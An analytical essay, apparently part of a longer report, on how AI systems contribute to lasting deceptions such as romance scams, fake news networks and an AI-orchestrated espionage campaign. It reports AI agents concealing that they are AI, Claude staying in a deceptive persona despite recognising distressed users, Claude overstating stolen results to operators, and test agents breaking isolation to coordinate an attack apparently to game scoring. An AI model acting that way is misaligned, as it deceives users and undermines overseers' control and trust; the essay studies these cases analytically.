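Reporting a die roll takes only a moment and involves no follow-up. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) describes a longer experiment, which imitated the trust-building stage of a romance-baiting scam over seven days. In these scams, criminals spend weeks or months building a relationship by text message before steering the victim into a fake investment.

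The researchers told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online, and that they would chat on WhatsApp with each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day. One partner was a person, and the other was an AI agent that had a human name, a job, hobbies and a family, and was instructed not to reveal what it was. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished the week. The conversations were platonic and used only text.

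Afterwards, participants rated how much they trusted each partner. The AI scored higher overall (p < 0.01), and its advantage was clearest on emotional trust and feelings of connection. The evidence for a difference in perceived reliability was weak. Most participants sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages, and one described chatting with it as "almost addictive".

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, as a stand-in for the fake investment platform. The AI succeeded with 46% of the 22 participants (about ten people) and the human partners with 18% (about four). The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, each with a different story, so some people may have wanted the productivity app more.

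The human partners were employees of the lead author's university, not professional scammers. They had six hours of training and took part as one of their regular duties. Outperforming them shows that an AI system can correspond attentively for a week, but not that it would outperform an experienced scammer.

The AI also made some obvious mistakes without being exposed. It forgot one participant's name and once introduced itself a second time, but it recovered by apologizing for being forgetful. A few participants briefly suspected that they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them decided they weren't. Once the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly said which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, which may be right, but some participants may also have had doubts they never mentioned, since they had agreed to keep chatting and had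 nothing to lose by doing so.

The researchers separately tested whether the models would admit to being AI when asked. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same instructions as the agent in the experiment, then asked each model five versions of the question, 20 times each. The models never admitted it in any of the 300 answers. A single sentence telling them to keep up the pretence was enough to prevent it, though these models are now old and newer ones may behave differently.

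Consent is a bigger problem for the experiment than its size. The participants knew they were in a university study, and both partners introduced themselves as part of the study team. People had agreed to talk to these strangers every day, whereas a real scammer has to attract and hold a target's attention. Participants also had good reason to think an app suggested within the study would be safe. Ethics rules make this hard to avoid, since researchers can't take people's savings as a test. But the 46% figure doesn't measure how many people would have invested money or would still have believed the story after three months.

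Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment over several days with newer models and human participants. Some simulations follow deception over longer sequences. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, a simulated customer remembers earlier dealings through fourteen cases and loses trust after catching a false claim. In *LH-Deception*, one model works through a series of linked tasks while another supervises it and tracks how far to trust it. Researchers can test many models cheaply this way, but no person is deceived, and a simulated customer may be easier or harder to fool than a real one.

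In the WhatsApp experiment, the researchers wrote the long-term plan, adapting it from real scammers' playbooks, and gave the AI a new agenda each morning. The AI spent the first three days getting acquainted and talking about work, food and childhood. On the fourth day, it pretended to be ill to win sympathy. On the fifth, it mentioned helping a friend improve an app, to prepare for the request on the seventh.

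The underlying models also relied on orchestration software (a program that divides work into tasks, stores progress and passes results from one task to the next) to carry information from day to day through the week. It summarised each day's chat and put the summaries into the next day's instructions, along with the last 20 messages. It also decided when to reply and when to restart a conversation that had gone quiet. In terms of the finance example, the researchers supplied the aim and the order of events, and their software served the same purpose as the director's private spreadsheet.

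However, the AI handled suspicion largely on its own. When one participant in the WhatsApp experiment asked whether her chat partner was using AI to write his answers, the AI replied that he was typing between work projects, and she believed it. The researchers had told the AI what to hide, but it came up with the excuse without anyone stepping in. The finance director, by contrast, had to recognise that the lender's question was dangerous and choose an explanation herself.

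## How have scammers and propagandists combined AI outputs into lasting campaigns?

In the WhatsApp experiment, researchers wrote a one-week plan, and an AI agent followed it with volunteers. Scammers and propagandists have used similar arrangements on far more people, without their consent. Most public knowledge of these campaigns comes from the AI companies whose services the operators used. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes two of the three clearest cases, a group of dating apps and a network of fake news sites. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes the third, a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men.

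| | Dating apps | Fake news sites | Indonesian romance scam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the aim | An app studio in China | An advertising agency in France, possibly for clients | Scam managers, very likely in Cambodia |
| Who wrote the sequence | The studio, as fixed stages of conversation | The agency, as a standard publishing routine | The scammers, as handovers between teams |
| What the AI produced | About 2.36 million chat messages | New and rewritten articles | Adverts, chat messages, translations and status reports |
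| What harm the company showed | At least 25,000 people chatted with invented partners; no figure for losses | Little genuine engagement | Claimed income of thousands of dollars a day, unverified |

### Thousands of invented partners

The studio in the dating-app case, which Anthropic labels GTG-15001, ran more than 20 apps and advertised them as fully human, but Claude wrote the messages for about three quarters of the profiles that users saw. Users had a limited number of matches and messages and could buy more with in-app coins, so the studio had a reason to keep every conversation going as long as possible.

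Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, at least 25,000 people who talked to them, and roughly 2.36 million messages. That is about 94 messages per person, or nearly seven a day. The true average may be lower, since 25,000 is a minimum, and the number of messages probably varied widely from person to person. If 20,000 people stopped after ten messages each, the other 5,000 would have received 432 each, or about 31 a day.

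The 2.36 million messages seem to include only those the Claude personas wrote, not the users' replies. They also leave out messages from the real people the studio hired, whose profiles made up the other quarter of those users saw. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these workers there were in addition to the 4,700 AI personas. If the same ratio held across the whole network, there were about 1,600, but one worker's profile could have appeared to a great many users. A small model from another company suggested three replies at a time for the workers to choose from. The studio mainly needed the workers for things Claude couldn't do, such as joining a live video call, which helped convince users that the app was genuine.

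The studio instructed its AI personas to take each conversation through a fixed sequence of stages. Anthropic does not list them, but an invented script could have four: introductions, everyday life, personal confidences, and talk of a future together. The operator writes a short instruction for each stage and a rule for moving on, such as after 20 messages. A program stores each user's current stage and latest messages. When a user called Tom, who has reached the third stage, writes at midnight, the program gives the model the instruction for that stage and his recent messages. The model writes one reply and its task is over. When Tom writes again the next evening, the program repeats the process.

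The operator has to write those instructions only once, whether the app has ten users or 25,000. If she improves the third instruction, every conversation that later reaches that stage will follow the new version. Writing 2.36 million messages by hand, at 30 seconds each, would take almost 20,000 hours, or two weeks of full-time work for nearly 250 people.

The operator of the dating apps didn't end up doing nearly all the work, which was the earlier worry about schemes made of conversations. This may be because light romantic conversation is easy to divide into single replies. A persona had no bank records to match and no colleagues who might contradict it, whereas the finance director had to tell the staff and the lenders compatible stories. The studio's software even tracked which users had begun to suspect that they were talking to a bot, a job that fell to the director in the finance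 example.

Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. The studio's instructions resembled those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, where users may know that their partner is an AI, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. But in a few cases, including some where users had disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude's reasoning identified the harm and it still continued in character.

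Anthropic reports no financial losses, so the harm it documents is that many people were wrong about whom they were confiding in. The two-week window is too short to show how long these relationships lasted, which for any of the 25,000 people could have been one evening or several months.

### Seventy newsrooms without journalists

Anthropic traced the fake news network, labelled GTG-54002, to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The network had about 70 websites that looked like independent local newsrooms and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

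The agency sent Claude standardised requests that fixed the format, length and number of links for every article. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and adapted others from real journalists' work, adding a political slant to suit readers in a particular country. Sometimes it rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different audiences. The agency published the results under the names of invented journalists and promoted them through about 70 matching accounts on X and more than 250 accounts that posed as ordinary commenters.

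This operation needed less sequencing than a romance scam because nobody had to lead a reader from one stage to the next. The lasting lie was that 70 newsrooms existed, and each new article made it a little more believable. The sites averaged 127 articles each, which made them look more like real newspapers than three articles would have. A request to rewrite one article didn't have to contain that lie, because the agency added it by inventing the newspaper and the byline.

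It did coordinate some of the timing. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for each site's region.

The network's purpose is less clear. Its politics changed from site to site, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agency worked for whoever was paying. Anthropic suspects that at least one client had a stake in the DRC-Rwanda conflict, but it could not identify any client and found no evidence that a government was in charge. It describes a "heavy focus" on the DRC, although the 318 articles it counted on the subject are less than 4% of the total. The network's early weeks provide somewhat better evidence, because most of the fake accounts following it then had ties to the DRC and its DRC page was the most popular.

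Few real people seem to have noticed the network's content. Anthropic rates the network two on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an influence operation spreads. A two means that the content appeared on several platforms, but only through the network's own sites and accounts. Anthropic credits its early intervention with stopping the network before it could build an audience, but that may be only part of the explanation. The near-identical articles appeared in September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers activity it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the network had at least eleven weeks to find readers. However, the agency designed the articles partly to improve the sites' search rankings, which might have brought readers later.

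An existing audience seems to matter more than the number of articles. In another case from the same report, a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to turn talking points into scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo, a local station that broadcast the material every day. Anthropic rated that operation a four. From the operator's reused templates and standing instructions, Anthropic also inferred that most of the planning took place before Claude received any request.

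### A romance scam with departments

The Indonesian case, which OpenAI calls Operation Date Bait, combined a romance scam with a task scam, in which victims pay to unlock earnings that do not exist. OpenAI divides scams like this into the "ping" (first contact), the "zing" (creating strong emotion) and the "sting" (taking the money).

The scammers first advertised a dating and escort service called Klub Romantis on social media, targeting men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The adverts led to an AI chatbot playing a flirtatious receptionist, which offered a menu of women and relationships and then directed the man to the messaging app Telegram. There, scammers used ChatGPT and some automated replies to keep flirting with him, and introduced him to a fake dating platform. They also used a feed of AI-written announcements to congratulate imaginary customers on their prizes.

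Once he trusted the receptionist, a "mentor" took over and pressed him to complete increasingly expensive "missions", such as buying a VIP card, supporting a woman in a competition, or paying a hotel deposit. Finally, the scammers invented a large fee to collect what they called the "kill". When he had sent as much as he could, they blocked him and marked his case as closed.

People designed this sequence and did much of the work themselves, in departments such as Lead Generation, Reception Team and Supervisor Team. ChatGPT wrote adverts and messages, and translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. It also produced daily status reports listing each victim, the staff assigned to him and the sum the scammers hoped to take at the end.

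The finance director kept that kind of record herself, in a private spreadsheet. The scammers still supplied the facts and calculated the sums, but they had a service write them up. Some of the record-keeping that a long deception depends on can therefore be done as another short task, which would look like ordinary office work if the scammers called their victims customers.

The scammers' messages suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify these claims, though it says the scam was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month". In a letter that OpenAI reproduces, the scammers demand 20.5 million rupiah from a victim, supposedly to correct a data-processing error. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at recent exchange rates it is closer to $1,200. Even at the lower figure, a few such payments a day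 would be enough to match the income the scammers claimed.

Working with WhatsApp, OpenAI later found another network in the Cambodian city of Poipet. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Poipet Scam Network Using ChatGPT Across Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026), it ran romance, investment and gambling scams, as well as scams in which its members posed as police. It may have contacted hundreds of people, and the total amount it took is unknown. Some of its accounts used ChatGPT to record workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some produced material consistent with human trafficking and forced labour. The people typing the requests may therefore be victims too, with little say over the plan.

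### Fake fronts and real editors

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two campaigns with more visible effects. The Russian one, which OpenAI calls Dark Clark, aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. It used a think tank called the Social Research Center as a front, with a fictitious head named Mia Clark.

People as well as machines can contribute to a plan without knowing it. The think tank's local employees were real, and according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, they interviewed experts and wrote reports for its website, apparently in good faith and unaware that Russians were behind it. Much like the finance director's report service, they did honest work for someone who hid its purpose from them.

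The Russian operators mostly used AI to write internal reports, according to Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*, but they also created forged documents and scripts for fake recordings. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI* describes a recording they spread during protests in Bolivia in May, in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off La Paz's water. The Bolivian government denied this. The denial is better evidence of an effect than the operators' own claims, some of which OpenAI could not confirm, but it doesn't show how many people believed the recording. OpenAI gave Dark Clark a five on the Breakout Scale, a higher rating than any operation it had previously reported.

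The Iranian campaign Bogus Bylines shows that false identities can last a long time with fairly modest output. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and draft pitches to editors. From July 2025 to October 2026, about a dozen real outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 of these articles. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports that OpenAI rated the articles four and the operators' social media comments, which attracted little attention, only two.

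LKM Company's network was also rated two, with roughly 90 times as many articles. The comparison is rough because different companies made the ratings, but it fits the Central African case. The Iranian operators reached the existing readers of real publications, while the French agency had to attract its own.

### What can the companies see?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies describing the misuse of their own products. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, so its cases can't show how common such campaigns are. A company may also find a case notable for reasons other than harm. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) includes a Chinese-origin campaign against American data centres and OpenAI itself, which OpenAI considered significant even though it found no evidence of meaningful spread.

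A company also can't report operators it never caught, and some of those it did catch were careless. *OpenAI uncovers global Chinese intimidation operation through one official’s use of ChatGPT* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes a Chinese law enforcement official who used ChatGPT like a diary to document a covert campaign against dissidents. A more discreet official might never have appeared in a threat report. The published cases may therefore make such campaigns seem more dramatic than they usually are and leave out some of the best-run ones.

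Even when a company catches someone, it may see only a small part of the operation. The official's campaign appeared to involve hundreds of staff, and other tools generated much of its content. ChatGPT refused the official's request for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. Hashtags attacking her appeared in late October anyway, and the official's later status reports suggested that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

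OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a Russian campaign to promote a supposed expert community. The campaign divided its work in a similar way. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that OpenAI's models wrote the promotional posts but not the website they advertised.

This makes it difficult to establish who wrote a plan. If a company finds no planning in its own records, a person or another company's model may have done it. The app studio put the stages of its dating conversations in its instructions to Claude, so it seems reasonable to credit the studio with them, but someone there could have asked an AI to draft those instructions. In that case, the studio would have supplied less of the plan than the table suggests, though it would still have chosen the aim and decided to use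 the draft.

Anthropic can't directly observe an influence operation once it goes live, so it relies on public sources and other companies' data. Outside researchers can see the live operation but not the work that went into it beforehand. In November 2026, a McGill University team identified nearly 300 Instagram and TikTok accounts that used AI-altered videos of real influencers to inflame tensions between Canada and the United States. According to The Straits Times' *Aim is to ‘polarise’*, the accounts posted thousands of videos, attracted about 20 million views, and reposted the scripts that had drawn the most engagement.

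So some large AI-run networks do get noticed, although a view doesn't mean the viewer believed the video. The researchers counted the network's posts and views and saw signs that it was based in Asia, but they could not establish who was behind it or whether the motive was money or propaganda. The companies that supplied the AI tools might know more about the operators but less about the audience.

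News coverage rarely supplies the missing detail. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026), for example, largely summarises OpenAI's February report. Social media platforms can disclose even less. Yang's *X Suspends 13,000 Accounts Linked To China, Russia And Iran* notes that X announced the suspensions in October without publishing detailed evidence or saying how many accounts were linked to each country.

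To estimate the harm a campaign caused, AI companies often have to rely on claims by its operators, who may have reasons to exaggerate. The people behind Dark Clark asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had not been involved. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* describes internal reports from the Iranian campaign that seemed to inflate its results with misleading calculations. Both groups apparently also used AI to mislead their own superiors or the people paying them. Scam workers who need to please a supervisor could have similar motives.

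Sources outside OpenAI confirm one of the scams in its February report, in which fake law firms offered to recover money people had already lost to fraud. The FBI and at least one impersonated law firm had publicly warned about it.

The companies also say little about what would have happened without AI. Anthropic defines "uplift" as how much more harm someone causes with AI than without it. Measuring uplift would require comparing these campaigns with similar ones that did not use AI, and Anthropic offers no such comparison for the dating apps or the news sites.

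OpenAI reports that an operation linked to Rybar, a Russian network, used ChatGPT to write a batch of social media posts, some of which received tens of thousands of views while others received almost none. It concludes that the AI-generated content was probably not decisive and that the popularity of the posting accounts mattered more. It also thinks that targeted adverts did much to attract victims in Date Bait. The Rybar posts support the point about popular accounts, but since ChatGPT wrote the whole batch, they can't show whether the operators would have produced as many without it.

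The Poipet network advertised jobs for "chatters" at a base salary of $800, presumably per month. At that rate, the 250 people needed to type Claude's messages for the dating apps would have cost roughly $100,000 for the two weeks. A successful studio might have been able to pay that, so the scheme may have been possible without AI. But the studio would also have had to recruit and train 250 people and trust them to keep the scheme secret.

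## How much of the plan must a person still supply?

The finance director in the furniture example had to make a new decision for nearly every document. The studio behind the dating apps wrote its stages of conversation once, and software then applied them to millions of messages. An operator can supply even less of the plan and leave the AI to work out the steps, and sometimes nobody supplies a plan at all.

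| Arrangement | Who decides what happens next | If the person leaves | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-by-task direction | The person, every time | The scheme stops after the current task | The finance director |
| Fixed script | Rules the person wrote earlier | It continues until the rules no longer fit | The dating apps |
| Aim and approvals | The AI, between approvals | It continues until the next approval | An espionage campaign in 2025 |
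| No human plan | The AI | Little changes | An attack by OpenAI's agents in 2026 |

### Where the services argument stops applying

Drexler's argument clearly covers cases where a person directs each task or writes a fixed script. A scripted scheme may run for weeks without its operator, but no AI in it plans ahead.

It is less clear whether the argument covers a system that works from an aim and occasional approvals. Suppose the finance director had given one AI system the accounts and her email in January, told it to keep the lenders satisfied until the December renewal, and approved its work once a month. The system would have to remember what the lenders had heard, recognise that the April question was dangerous, and send the staff notice before the July report. She would still supply the aim, but little else of what she supplied in the original example.

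This system may still count as a bounded service, as a defender of such services could argue, because its task ends in December. But it is much less reassuring than a service with tight limits on time and resources. With eleven months to satisfy the lenders, it might benefit from hiding its mistakes from the director.

Drexler's argument therefore weakens gradually as the task gets longer, as the system carries more information from step to step, and as it chooses more of the steps itself. When one system remembers everything and chooses every step throughout a scheme, the scheme no longer consists of separate bounded tasks, and the argument gives little reason to expect that the system won't deceive people on its own initiative.

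### A campaign with a few human decisions

The best-documented case of an AI working from a human's aim and approvals is a spying operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. The company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

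The group wanted to steal information, not to keep anyone believing a story, so the case is much better evidence about who plans a long covert operation than about who could keep a suspicious lender calm.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, such as looking for weaknesses, breaking in and sorting through the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved a few important steps, including the move from looking around to attacking, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of what to take.

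In one of the report's two examples, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours going through a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. If the low ends of these ranges go together and the high ends go together, the person contributed about 3% to 5% of the combined time. That is well below the 10% to 20% of total effort that Anthropic attributes to people across the whole campaign, presumably because they also did other work.

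Even the higher estimate may be too low. Anthropic inferred it from the pace and volume of requests to Claude. If the operators spent a week arguing about which companies to target, or checked the stolen data by hand on their own computers, none of that would appear in its records.

The percentages also seem to leave out the work of building the system. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had to build the framework that ran the operation before anyone could type in a target and click a button. He called building it "the hardest part of this entire system." He still thought the AI had made a big difference, estimating that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people.

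### Who divided the work?

The campaign only partly fits the argument about human planners. At the bottom of the system, separate instances of Claude each received a single technical job that looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for real security companies and to be running defensive tests, so they deceived the AI too. Much like the finance director's report service, these instances did honest work based on a false premise.

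But Claude also divided the larger attack into those jobs. The system kept separate records for each target over several days, so it could resume work without a person reconstructing what had happened. The finance director did this kind of work herself when she kept a private spreadsheet and decided what to send first.

Anthropic's account leaves it unclear how much of the plan Claude worked out for itself. In one passage, Anthropic credits Claude with breaking the attack into tasks, but in another it credits the framework's "orchestration logic" with tracking progress and moving the operation from one phase to the next. The people who built the framework may have fixed the phases in advance and left Claude to improvise within each one, or Claude may have chosen the phases and so supplied much more of the plan. The orderly sequence Anthropic describes suggests that people wrote at least the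 outline, though a capable model might well have arrived at the same sequence.

Klein told CyberScoop that the group was mostly active from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently did nothing on a Chinese holiday. He mentioned these hours as a clue to the group's nationality. Since an AI system can run without breaks, they probably also mean that the system didn't run for long without a person present.

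### False reports to the operators

Claude often overstated its results to its operators. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic calls this hallucination, and nothing in its account indicates that the model was trying to mislead anyone, so it may not count as deception, though an operator who believed the claims would still be wrong.

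These errors matter in a lasting deception because the operator needs accurate records to keep a false story consistent. The finance director could mislead the lenders for months because her spreadsheet accurately recorded what she had told everyone. If an AI system kept that record and wrongly noted in July that the staff had received the notice about the new software, the next report would rely on a story that half the company had never heard.

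The operators of GTG-1002 had to check Claude's results carefully for this reason, and Anthropic considers the problem an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. According to CyberScoop, the diagram of the campaign shows at least four steps where a person checks Claude's output or sends it back for more work. Some of the human involvement may therefore have been meant to catch mistakes rather than to stay in charge.

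### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Several security specialists thought Anthropic had exaggerated. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when everyone else has to put up with flattery, refusals and nonsense. He seems to misread the figure, which measures how much of the work Claude did, not how well it did it. The campaign had a handful of successes in about 30 attempts, and Claude invented some of its results, so the attackers' experience was not so different from the one Tentler describes for everyone else.

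Other researchers compared Claude to hacking tools that have been useful for decades without making hackers much more dangerous. Ars Technica also asked whether the group would have broken into more organisations if people had done more of the work, which nobody outside the group can answer.

A more serious complaint is that outsiders can't check the account. Investigators usually publish technical traces of an attack, known as indicators of compromise. Other organisations can use these to find out whether the same attacker has targeted them, according to *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. Anthropic's report contained none, though Klein said the company had shared them privately with technology firms and research labs.

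Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but noted that it was still unclear how often people had to intervene. Anthropic's estimate of that number, which matters most here, is "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign", as quoted by Ars Technica. This covers the major decisions and may leave out a lot of routine checking.

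If the sceptics are right, people directed more of the operation than Anthropic believes and came closer to directing the AI task by task. The AI would then be less impressive, but the case would be a better example of a person supplying the plan for a set of bounded tasks.

### What operators kept for themselves in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes hacking operations with varying amounts of human direction. In a Russian espionage case, a person chose each target and Claude carried out much of the work. In other cases, groups of AI agents worked on several victims at once for hours or days with very little supervision. People still tended to make some decisions themselves, mainly which targets to pursue, how to make money from what the AI found, and whether its results were any good.

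This matches Drexler's expectation that people would keep the strategic decisions, although the operators may have had different reasons for reviewing results and for choosing targets. They have to review results because the AI makes mistakes, and they will probably do less of this as it makes fewer. They choose the targets because they want something in particular. A spy who needs the plans for a certain drone gains nothing from an operation against an unrelated target, however reliable the AI becomes. People therefore seem likely to keep choosing targets for longer than they keep checking results.

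It is now much easier to avoid building the framework, which Klein called the hardest part in 2025. Anthropic found that anyone can now download frameworks that reproduce much of the same structure, and that several of the operations used them. One French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and got inside at least 14. That is a higher success rate than GTG-1002's, but a political party's website is probably an easier target than a major technology company.

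Some operators gave the AI little more than a general goal, such as retrieving data from a long list of organisations, and let it examine each one, write the programs it needed and keep trying until it had finished. Anthropic observes that these operators often didn't understand the systems they were breaking into. They might not be able to explain the plan that achieved their goal.

Anthropic also mentions a fleet of thirteen AI agents that collected publicly available material on a schedule with "no human in the loop". This is closer to a fixed script than to an AI planning for itself, because people had decided what kind of material to collect and when to run the agents. Operators still supply the plan if they write it in advance and the system follows it in their absence.

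Several of the most serious intrusions in the report came from operations in which a person directed every step, so more autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more harm. According to Anthropic, autonomy lets operators use fewer resources on each attempt, so they can make more attempts and target victims who previously weren't worth the trouble. The damage each attempt does depends on many other things.

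### Could an AI manage the whole year?

The operators in these cases delegated work that lasted hours or days, while the finance director's scheme lasted twelve months. The usual measure of how long a task an AI can handle is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by how long a task takes a human expert. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. The model itself may take much more or less time.

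AI time horizons have risen quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Claude Mythos later reached at least 16 hours. In January 2026, METR (2026) calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

The measure counts hours of work, not calendar time. If the finance director spent four hours a month on her scheme, the whole year would take 48 hours. That is only three times the result for Mythos, less than two doublings away, so a year-long deception might be more feasible than it sounds.

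That comparison is probably too generous to the AI. METR's estimates for the best models are very uncertain. The range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks in the test. The early progress may also have been easier than it looked. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

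The kind of task matters more than these statistical problems. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points to limitations that METR itself has acknowledged. A computer scores the tasks, the model doesn't have to deal with other agents, and mistakes rarely carry a heavy penalty. A long deception, by contrast, consists largely of dealing with other people. Nobody can score it until the end, and one careless sentence to a lender could ruin it.

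Succeeding half the time would also be nowhere near good enough, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says of AI work in general in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. Suppose an AI system had to produce all 48 of the finance director's documents without a serious error, and errors were independent. If it got each document right 99% of the time, it would have about a 62% chance of getting through the year. At 80%, the chance would be about 1 in 45,000. The real odds would be better, since many errors would go unnoticed and the system could correct others, but even small error rates compound over many documents, so a few minutes of human checking can help a great deal.

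In November 2026, METR published new measurements that include longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of them useful.

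Deciding what to tell a suspicious lender also takes judgment, and Christiano's point about clear measures of success applies. The finance director won't know until December whether her answer in April was good, but she will know within a day or two whether the lender has stopped asking. A model trained only on whether the questions stop might become very good at calming people without learning to maintain a story for a year.

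Evidence from ordinary work also suggests that people still have plenty to do. The Russian technology site iXBT.com reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI found its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. OpenAI's researchers said the main ideas behind its latest models had still come mostly from people.

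These results are well below what a 16-hour horizon would suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that METR's chart greatly overstates how long a task AI can handle in real research. However, OpenAI warns that its staff may have given the agents different kinds of tasks as the models improved, which makes the trend hard to interpret. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

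Nobody seems to have measured how much of their own time a dishonest operator would still have to spend on a long scheme, though that is what would matter most to them. A time horizon can't show this. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) points out that estimating how much AI speeds up research would require knowing how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, and checking the output. Estimating how much it speeds up fraud would require the same information.

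### When nobody supplies the plan

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents in a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although no person had told them to. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated and worked together, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

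People had set up the test but had not planned the attack. The services argument gives little reassurance here, because agents that coordinate over several days are no longer doing separate tasks. However, the agents' apparent interest in the scoring came from the task they were given, not from a goal beyond it. The attack also lasted only a few days, so it is weak evidence about whether agents could keep up a deception for months without a person to plan it.

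## Can a careless operator build a lasting deception without meaning to?

An operator who uses only small, separate tasks might mislead people for a long time without planning to. She could pass on a false claim that later tasks treat as fact, keep reusing whichever messages bring in the most money, or retrain a service on the results of a whole campaign. Nobody at OpenAI planned the attack on Hugging Face either, though in that case the agents could communicate and work together.

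### One mistake in the product file

Suppose an honest shop owner sells air purifiers online. In January, she asks an AI service to summarise the manufacturer's manual. The manual says the filter material meets a laboratory standard, but the summary says a laboratory tested the purifier and found it removes 99% of pollen. The owner skims the summary and saves it in her product file.

In February, an advertising service uses the file to write an advert about the laboratory test. In March, a customer asks whether the 99% figure is real, and the reply service, which has only the file, says that it is. In April, a review website copies the figure from the advert. In May, the owner asks a research service to check the claim. The service finds the review and reports that an independent source agrees.

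Only the summary service made anything up. The product file then kept the story consistent, as the finance director's private spreadsheet did. Unlike the finance director, the shop owner believes the story.

The claim about the purifier can last because nothing in the business depends on it being true. A purifier that removes 80% of pollen looks just like one that removes 99%. The hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign, by contrast, could discover that a password from Claude was false by trying it.

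Services may introduce such claims fairly often. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) tested seven models on tasks from six stages of software development. The rate of what it calls active deception was about 50% under neutral instructions, 56% when the prompt offered a reward and 68% when it applied pressure, though not every model changed in the same direction. System design had the highest rate, at 65%. This is a bad stage for a false claim, since programmers build the later stages on the design. The benchmark exists to study deception, so its rates are probably higher than in ordinary work.

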